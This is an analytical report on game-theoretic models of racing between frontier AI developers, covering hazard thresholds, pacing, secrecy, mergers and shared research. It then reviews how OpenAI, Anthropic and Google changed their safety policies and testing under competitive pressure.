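The same economists study doubt about a rival more directly in a second model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks made at Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the model, a developer that stops cannot restart, and the danger ends when both developers have stopped. Each suspects that the other may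 be of a type that never stops, and learns only after a delay that the other has stopped.

The result depends on how likely each developer thinks it is that the other is willing to stop. In the paper's main example, with a hazard of 1 a year and an average delay of two years, the model's formulas give thresholds of about 9% and 17%. Below 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, developers may all stop at once or may never stop. Above 17%, a willing developer does better by stopping first and hoping the other follows, which makes an endless race between two willing developers less likely but still possible.

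Those thresholds are low because the danger is extreme. A hazard of 1 a year means a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. When the technology is less dangerous, developers need to trust each other more before they will stop. With a hazard of 0.6, which is still very dangerous, every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless each side believes there is at least a 38% chance that the other is willing to stop.

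### What safety research changes

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.025 and 0.05, because pacing now gives up less growth. A hazard of 0.06, which allowed both equilibria, is now above both cutoffs, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. But racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, since a race then moves only slowly into danger.

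Research that makes overshooting the threshold less deadly can make disaster more likely. Suppose that better containment cuts the hazard from 0.06 to 0.04 without moving the threshold. Pacing is no longer an equilibrium, so two developers that had been pacing at no risk start a race with a 33% chance of disaster in ten years. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect. So it matters whether safety research lets developers go further safely or only makes going too far less dangerous.

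The assumption that safety research progresses at a fixed rate, g, is weak. If a hard problem cut g to 0.2, the cutoffs would rise to 0.08 and 0.16. At a hazard of 0.06, pacing would then collapse and leave only racing, just when safety research had fallen behind. Developers also do much of the safety research themselves, and some of it may need the most capable models, which would make g depend on the speeds they choose. And since a higher threshold protects both developers equally, no matter which one does the research, each has a reason to leave the work to the other.

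Nobody can measure the threshold directly, either. If the developers set it too high, pacing removes only part of the danger, and only that part counts in its favour. For example, if the hazard is 0.06 under racing and still 0.03 under pacing, racing is worth more (9.1) than pacing (7.7).

### How much danger an equilibrium can contain

So far, developers have responded only to current positions, but they can also respond to past behavior. Each can pace as long as the other has always paced, and race forever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds the equivalent of the upper cutoff, then for a wide range of profit functions, pacing from the threshold can be sustained exactly when it is more profitable than racing. The threat is harsh, and a false alarm would start the race it was meant to prevent. The earlier pacing strategy is more forgiving, since a developer that got ahead by mistake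 can wait for the other.

With memory, two developers can also make a less reassuring deal, in which they take turns racing above the threshold. They can earn more this way than by pacing if the hazard is in the middle range and a racing developer's profit grows fast enough to outweigh both discounting and the hazard. The public would still face the hazard, even though the developers would be cooperating.

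The paper also sets an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, which holds in every equilibrium, whether or not the developers remember. A developer can always guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing, because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster and so can be relied on, to some extent, not to run too far ahead. Being able to count on that minimum later raises the minimum it can secure now, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step back to the start. An equilibrium with too much danger too soon would give a developer less than this minimum, so it can't exist.

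The ceiling holds only if r is greater than α and g is above one half, which excludes the example used so far. It can also be very loose. With r at 0.30, g at 0.9, and α and β unchanged, the upper cutoff is 0.02. Yet even at a hazard of 0.5 a year, the guaranteed minimum is no better than the payoff from racing, so the ceiling equals the risk of racing all the way. Even where the ceiling is tighter, a constant hazard pushes it towards 100% for distant dates, because developers who discount future profits heavily have little reason to care about a disaster far in the future.

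### Work that rivals cannot see

A developer can respond to a rival's sprint only if it notices the sprint. In an extension of the pacing model, a new AI system becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A developer can therefore race in secret while its rival is still pacing. By the time the rival reacts, the cheater has a lead that the rival can't undo.

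If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, developers can't sustain pacing at any lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, they can at every lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain pacing only up to a certain lag. In the example, this maximum is about 6.3 years at a hazard of 0.075, 2.1 years at 0.06, and ten weeks at 0.051. With a lag of 2.1 years, sprinting in secret gives the cheater a lead equal to about a year of racing. When the rival's faster models start to appear, the cheater is earning about 24% more than it would have by pacing, and the rival 10% less.

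The lag therefore brings back the temptation payoff. If the lag is long enough to make cheating worth more than 10, the trust problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing by both sides remains an equilibrium at every lag, even above the upper cutoff.

Developers may well keep their most useful models to themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that of 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One suggested that a company would keep its strongest model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it (trained on its outputs), partly to stop rivals from distilling it themselves. Others pointed to pressures towards openness, such as leaks, a culture of boasting, and the money to be made from sales. These are only a few people's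 expectations, and they don't indicate how long the lag before release would be.

Outsiders can't easily measure AI development inside companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), there is no standard way to report on these systems. The paper recommends that developers disclose the systems' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems but could get it only through oversight.

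A developer may gain by solving this problem itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that it could let in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor (such as the nonprofit METR) with nearly the same access as an employee. If rivals can see that a developer isn't sprinting in secret, they have less reason to sprint themselves. An evaluator allowed to report only on safety tests, or only to the public months later, would do much less to shorten the lag.

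The extension probably understates the problem in one respect, because it treats a hidden model as harmless and useless until release. A developer can use the model to speed up its own research, which would lengthen its secret lead, and the model could cause a disaster before any outsider knew it existed.

But more transparency doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, developers can sometimes agree to stop on the same day. If news of a stop travels fast, each is tempted to keep racing that day and stop only after seeing the other do so. In the paper's main example, if each developer thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, cutting the average delay in learning of a rival's stop to less than about 2.3 years destroys the agreement. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if the delay falls below about seven months, so a partial improvement in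 monitoring could leave the developers worse off. This result depends on stops being permanent. Otherwise, a developer that stopped could restart if its rival failed to follow.

### When developers disagree about the danger

In both models, everyone knows the hazard. Suppose instead that developer A puts it at 0.03 a year and B at 0.12. By A's estimate, racing is worth 12.5 and pacing 10, so A races whatever B does. B would slow down if it were ahead, but A would soon catch up and pass it. After that, A sets the frontier, so B can't lower the hazard by holding back and would only lose money. So B races too, even though it puts the chance of disaster within ten years at 70%.

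The developer with the lowest estimate of the hazard therefore determines how fast both go. To B, A looks just like the type that never stops in *Racing to Ruin*, even though A is acting rationally on its own estimate. Promises and inspections don't help much, because A doesn't want to pace. Evidence might help. If new experiments persuaded A that the hazard was 0.06, pacing would become an equilibrium without any change in the payoffs or in the trust between them.

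Such disagreement is common among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 43% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Those views are compatible, but they show how people can share a concern and still fall on different sides of a cutoff. The survey didn't cover the heads of AI companies, whose estimates matter most for the race.

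Shared uncertainty can also start a race. Suppose both developers think the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 0.12. The average is 0.06, and if they knew the hazard was exactly that, they would prefer to pace. But racing is worth 20 if there is no danger and 5.9 if there is, an average of about 12.9, which is more than pacing is worth. A developer that races gains a lot if the technology turns out to be safe, while its loss is capped if the technology is dangerous. Research that narrows the estimates is therefore valuable even if it doesn't change the average, although a firm finding of no danger would speed up development.

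Another kind of danger could remain even after everyone stops, for example if nobody could withdraw a risky technology once it was in use. Fudenberg and Koh show that only growth in this lasting hazard, not its existing level, discourages a further step. The same growth discourages developers less when the hazard is already high, because they have less left to lose. Suppose another year of development would add 0.02 to the hazard. With r at 0.15, this would reduce a developer's remaining value by about 8% if the hazard is already 0.10, but by only about 4% if it is 0.30.

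### More rivals and other motives

The argument for stopping in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of developers if all of them can see each other perfectly, because each knows that the others will see it stop, and the last one still racing prefers to stop once the rest have. Trust is harder to extend to more rivals. If a developer is 90% sure of each rival, independently of the others, it is 90% sure that a single rival will slow down but only 66% sure that all of four rivals will. One frontier developer that doesn't slow down is enough to bring the hazard back. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

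Rivals also have motives besides profit. Cowen (2026) writes in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each sincerely believe that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, and that it would be best for the world if their own company won. Cowen bases this on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, and it fits the founders' long public rivalry.

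In the pacing model, distrust of a rival's AI raises β, the loss a developer suffers from the rival's progress. This lowers the lower cutoff but not the upper one, so pacing becomes possible at smaller hazards but still requires the trust that these men are said to lack. Faith in one's own AI raises α, which raises both cutoffs and makes racing more attractive throughout. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who'll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue is shared. If developers agreed with him, α and β would both be lower, and the range in which they depend on each other's trust would shrink.

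A developer that cared about the public would slow down even more readily. In the model, a developer loses only its future profits in a disaster, which is why the cutoffs are so high. The two developers in the example would knowingly race at a hazard just under 0.05 a year, accepting an almost 40% chance of disaster over ten years.

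## Would fewer developers, shared research or one careful developer slow the race?

A developer that speeds up improves its chances against its rivals but increases the danger to all of them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan separates these two effects to find out how much each contributes to racing and which policies would weaken them.

The model covers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. Otherwise, each ends up with a valuable company, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A developer that finishes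 a year before both rivals, who finish together, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish at the same time.

### What a month of delay is worth

Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means more months of exposure to the models at each level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month:

V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x)

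Here x is the share of computing power that goes into capability research. H is the total hazard over the takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). H′ is the rate at which H rises with x, and τ is the rate at which the takeoff shortens as x rises. When x is 50%, one extra percentage point shortens the takeoff by 0.11 months and adds about 0.009 to H. The change in H per month, H′/τ, is therefore about 0.083, or 8.3%. If all three developers each took one month longer over the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

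A developer weighs this against what it loses by waiting. A month's delay reduces its expected payoff by 0.25% because later profits are worth less, and by another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. The safety it creates by waiting protects all three developers, but it counts only its own third of the benefit. It therefore waits only if the total safety benefit of a month's delay is at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

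For N developers, this threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. If one rule sets the same research share for every developer, a delay changes no one's odds of winning and all of the hazard counts, so the threshold is only r, or 0.25%.

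| | Threshold for a month's delay | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize would by itself lower it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. But if each developer already counted all the hazard it adds, removing the contest would contribute only 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65%. The order matters because a developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight, relative to the hazard, to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

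If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it comes first, 20% if it comes after making developers count all the hazard, and 44% on average. So the two remedies overlap a great deal. Making developers count all the hazard would, on its own, close 61% of the gap when the risk is 75%, and 80% when it is 25%, which is more than removing the contest would close in that case.

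### Where the numbers come from

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three developers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offers them "for the sake of example". In the same example, strict regulation based on risk assessments could cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates from it how fast safety research must progress. The resulting rate is optimistic, since a year of safety research removes 64% of the hazard at every later level of capability. If safety research did not reduce the hazard, delay would only add exposure, and full speed would be the best choice even under a common rule.

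Nobody has measured the strength of the contest either. Gan assumes that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then picks the contest strength that produces that share. Discounting and the ignored hazard account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, so the contest has to account for the rest.

Another possible explanation is that developers think the danger is smaller. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, they would race at least this fast even if there were no prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, though the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

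The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so slowing down adds more exposure per month and becomes less attractive. The median forecasts Gan quotes run from 9 to 18 months, so the fit fails across a good part of the plausible range. If the contest stays as strong as in the 18-month case, developers race even harder in shorter takeoffs, and removing the contest first still closes more than 90% of the gap.

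The common rule looks close to a halt but isn't quite one, because the model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of it would be about 1.7 times all the computing power the developers had at the start. I doubt that investors would pay for such growth while capabilities barely moved. With a maximum delay of 12 months, the best common rule allows a research share of 7.7% and leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. That is perhaps a fairer picture of what a rule could do in practice.

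### More developers or fewer

With a single developer there is nobody to beat and nobody else's loss to ignore, so the threshold shrinks to r and the developer goes as slowly as under the common rule. The second developer does most of the damage:

| Developers | Threshold | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
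| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

So a merger that left two developers would help, but much less than one that left a single developer. The table assumes that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, having more developers can make each one slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

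Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Gan's model gives each additional developer its own computing power, whereas theirs divides a fixed pool of resources among more companies, each of which then spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. The 2013 race model mostly produces the same result. This agreement gives the conclusion some support because the models are set up differently, though all three assume a large reward for being first.

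Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that the effect of resources depends on the number of competitors, which matters because many proposals would limit the computing power that developers can buy. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can make the race safer when there are few companies, because companies can then spend more on safety as well as speed, but they make a crowded race more dangerous. The economists therefore see merit in combining fewer competitors with more support for each.

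### One careful developer

If only one of Gan's three developers adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. With a milder limit, a 10% research share, the proportion is only slightly higher, at about 30%. One developer adopting that limit lowers the risk to 68%, while a common rule would lower it to 52%.

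Even this modest gain depends heavily on how the model divides the danger among developers. Here each developer produces a third of the hazard, so one that almost stops would cut the risk to about 61% even if its rivals didn't react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most advanced developer creates danger, so one developer's restraint doesn't reduce the risk while a rival races ahead.

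Being careful also lowers a developer's own expected payoff, by about a fifth according to Gan's formulas. The careful developer is more likely to survive, but its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. Every developer would therefore like one of the others to be the careful one.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a company that can convincingly commit to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one developer slows down slightly depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three companies and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three companies, so rivals don't react.

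In Gan's model, each developer also chooses one speed for the whole takeoff, so it cannot slow down briefly to see how its rivals respond, as a leader can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### More safety research without a speed limit

A government could require more safety work without limiting speed. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75.0% to 53.6%, a larger reduction than one careful developer achieves. But with the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be only 4.1%.

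Safer research makes speed less dangerous, so developers raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which cancels some of the requirement's effect. The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive. If developers learned 25% more each month, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but they would speed up and bring it back to 66%. This is a milder version of the backfire effect that Stafford and colleagues found, since the faster race cancels only part of the benefit.

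Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord doesn't change each developer's threshold, so the race continues. The audits could still make the race less deadly by increasing safety work, but the model doesn't show by how much. A voluntary pledge on speed would fail too. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% at which a racing developer would accept it. This result again depends on the assumption that nobody can respond to a broken pledge.

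In the result for the 25% requirement, a quarter of computing power goes to safety and three quarters to capability research, which leaves none for customers. Customers also get none in the race with four developers. This can happen because Gan doesn't count income from customers in the developers' payoffs. If that income were included, developers would have a reason to keep some computing power out of the race, and customers might also reward safety.

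*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the second possibility some support. In its model, one AI provider serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot and pay for its mistakes. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefits of safer AI. But Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad legal advice and excludes catastrophes, the harms customers are least able to judge in advance.

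Customers can also make the race worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose market share to less cautious competitors. So leaving customers out could bias the results in either direction.

### If everyone published their findings

In Gan's model, the race slows even with no limit on speed if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. They all then work from the same findings, so going faster no longer helps anyone get ahead and win the prize.

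Full publication also solves the problem of ignored hazard. When developers work separately, one that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but bears only a third of the joint loss from the added danger. When they share all their research, its extra work brings the common finishing date forward by only a third as much, so it gets a third of the benefit and bears a third of the loss. The threshold then falls to r, and developers choose the common rule's pace on their own.

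The AI Futures Project proposes using the same incentive on a smaller scale. Companies would reserve some computing power for safety research and publish what they do with it. A company that secretly used this reserve for capability research would pay for all of that research but share the results with all its competitors.

In practice, developers usually publish their findings late and keep some research private, and both can put them ahead. By Gan's formula, publishing six months late could give a developer a head start that multiplies its odds against a rival by up to 1.6. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

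The result also depends on developers agreeing about the danger. On a shared frontier, speed depends on their average effort. Suppose one of three developers thinks the danger is negligible and puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, while the others put in none. The average is about 17%, and Gan's figures for similar shares suggest about a 60% chance of catastrophe. The two cautious developers can't keep the research from being used, because everyone has it.

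Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expected openness to make the race more dangerous. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work close to the frontier. A leader that needs six more months to build in its safety measures would then lose its lead by taking that time. Having more competitors near the frontier also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

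The two accounts differ because Gan assumes sharing so complete that no developer has a lead, while Bostrom describes leads that shrink but still matter. The world is likely to get partial openness, which looks more like Bostrom's case.

A model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows how partial sharing could hurt. In it, two developers can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe release costs its developer as much as a safe one would earn. Tests are perfect, early and late profits count equally, and a developer that releases first keeps 80% of the market. If the two products' flaws are unrelated, the paper's formulas give a stag hunt, in which each developer waits if it expects the other to wait. If the products share all their flaws, the game becomes a prisoner's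 dilemma, in which each developer releases early whatever the other does, although they would earn more if both waited.

A head start is more valuable when products are similar, because a developer whose product turns out to be safe can then be sure that its rival's is also safe and will compete with it. Sharing research after a delay could make developers' products more alike without removing the head start. But Choi and colleagues also find that when tests are poor and flaws are shared, each developer may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe, so neither releases it even when an early release would be worthwhile.

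Publishing finished AI models raises a separate problem, because attackers get them too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models AI releases and software vulnerabilities. It finds that public release leads to a race in which everyone must keep improving just to hold their position, while a temporary gap in capability improves welfare. Its estimates of what AI systems can do come from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

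### The danger of having only one

Gan's numbers could be read as a case for merging all developers into one, since a single developer has no one to race. But the model leaves out how much power a developer with no rivals would have. Davidson and Hadshar, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), conclude that such a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure.

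They accept that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers. But teams within it might still compete, and regulation could slow separate developers too. They find it unclear how a merger would affect the race with China, which might speed up in response.

Their main worry is a coup. A single project could keep the most advanced systems to itself, because it would not need to sell them to keep up with competitors. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to discover that its AI had secret loyalties. Separate developers limit each other without anyone's permission, while a single project that grew strong enough might ignore any checks and balances a government had written into its charter.

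Reducing competition would also have ordinary economic drawbacks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models how often developers release new systems, leaving out any risk of catastrophe. A cartel that maximises joint profit releases less often than competitors do, while a planner acting for society would release more often. If AI is fairly safe, the slower pace that looks good in Gan's model is mostly a loss to customers.

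How to weigh these considerations depends largely on the size of the danger. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, though they say many people put it higher. On their estimate, slowing down can reduce the risk by at most ten percentage points, and a merger that made a permanent dictatorship much more likely would do more harm than good. If the risk started at 75%, the same merger might look worthwhile.

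Some proposals try to keep the benefits of concentration while reducing the danger. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that one or more corporations develop AGI within a framework set by government, with shareholders from many countries and stronger corporate governance. This would spread the profits more widely, but owning shares in a developer does not by itself give control over its most powerful systems. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues favour a public project that puts safety before speed. It would add a competitor but might encourage the others to be more careful.

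In Gan's model, a binding rule on all developers produces the same pace as having a single developer. The rule also keeps several developers in place to watch each other, so merging them is better only if governments would find it easier to control one very powerful project than to enforce a speed limit on several weaker ones.

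## What have AI companies done under competitive pressure?

No government enforces a speed limit like the one in Gan's model, so each developer decides how cautious it can be. Most race models predict that competition will reduce safety, while Amodei thinks it can also improve it. Developers have now made enough public decisions to compare with both views, although their motives are often hard to distinguish.

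### How good practice could spread

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest statement of the race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei argues that a careful developer publishes safety techniques that others can adopt. Its responsible practices attract the best recruits, which encourages rivals to adopt similar practices, and its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei adds that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

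His most concrete evidence concerns hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This mechanism is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and can judge a developer's practices better than most customers can. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, he refers to the practice only as "X", and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Safety policies are a better example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stronger safeguards on stronger models, in September 2023. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, later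 that year.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can pull others upwards more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic builds a stronger model to keep its influence, its rivals have to build stronger models too, but if it slows down, it may lose that influence. In Gan's model, a developer that slows to the safest pace while its rivals don't gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize. Rivals should therefore be more likely to copy good practices that require little sacrifice than to copy a slowdown. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead, but he also wants governments and industry to govern the pace together.

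### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the change to its requirements, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

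Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The conditions make the clause stricter than the single sentence suggests. Still, if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead the others to lower their safeguards, even if each kept them slightly stronger than the careless developer's.

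A developer's threat to relax its safeguards can also deter a rival from relaxing its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes how two developers can keep each other careful by threatening to race after any breach. The threat works only if the rival prefers joint caution to a joint race, and a developer that releases a dangerous system without safeguards may not have that preference.

OpenAI's framework was still in force in May 2026, when the company called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding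 successful attempts. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy ended its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

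Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

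| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
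| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contributions to AI research have plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. Weaker models can still be dangerous, but they don't trigger the first two commitments.

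The last row describes the multipolar trap, where Anthropic remains free to choose either course. The second row is the stag hunter's strategy of being careful if everyone else is. It fails if even one competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't get strong evidence that all of them are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The first row matches the 2013 race model, in which a bigger lead allows more safety. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a developer loses least by testing a rival's intentions when its lead is small, and Anthropic doesn't commit to trying such a test. The third row is a written version of the race to the top, limited to improvements that would burden Anthropic no more than they burden the competitor.

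Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Whether that is true depends partly on where the danger comes from. One developer's restraint lowers the risk in Gan's model, but not in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* while a rival races ahead. Anthropic also says it would lose safety research and influence by pausing, and neither model includes those losses.

The new policy also allows for "marginal risk analysis", in which a developer argues that its model adds little danger because other developers' models pose much of it anyway. Several developers can truthfully argue this at the same time. Suppose two of them have equally dangerous models, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether one or both go ahead. Each can say that withdrawing its own model would not lower the risk, so both go ahead and neither counts the risk as its own.

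Anthropic has set conditions on using this argument. If it relies on the argument when the industry's risk is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it did to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Openly admitting that competition affects safety decisions is also better than making a promise the company would break under pressure. But the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

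Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected pressure from careless competitors, before any of them had forced it to. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### Less time for tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months in the past. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish a safety report on it. People therefore used the model before outsiders could check what Google had found, though the delay doesn't prove that Google skipped its tests.

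In the same April update as the clause on rivals, OpenAI described a growing set of automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence" of new models, alongside slower expert reviews. It also moved persuasion, such as political manipulation, out of the framework and into its other policies. Automation can make testing more frequent and consistent, but automated tests mostly find the problems their designers thought of. For example, when OpenAI's own staff used its long-running model, it failed in ways the earlier tests had missed.

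Anthropic (2026) reports some lapses of its own in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company then extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. That could be true, but the change would also suit a company that wanted to move faster.

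A later change looks more like a response to a deadline. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, which no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model covered by that standard. Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard addressed came mainly from large numbers of users, not from the few employees able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but because Anthropic published it a week before the launch, the company can't easily show that the launch didn't influence the change.

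According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

AI companies released models quickly in autumn 2026, even as their leaders called for a slower pace. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra by early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress at the frontier, since some models are cheaper or smaller variants of others. But each one needs tests and safeguards, so companies have less time to learn from one model before releasing the next.

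### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

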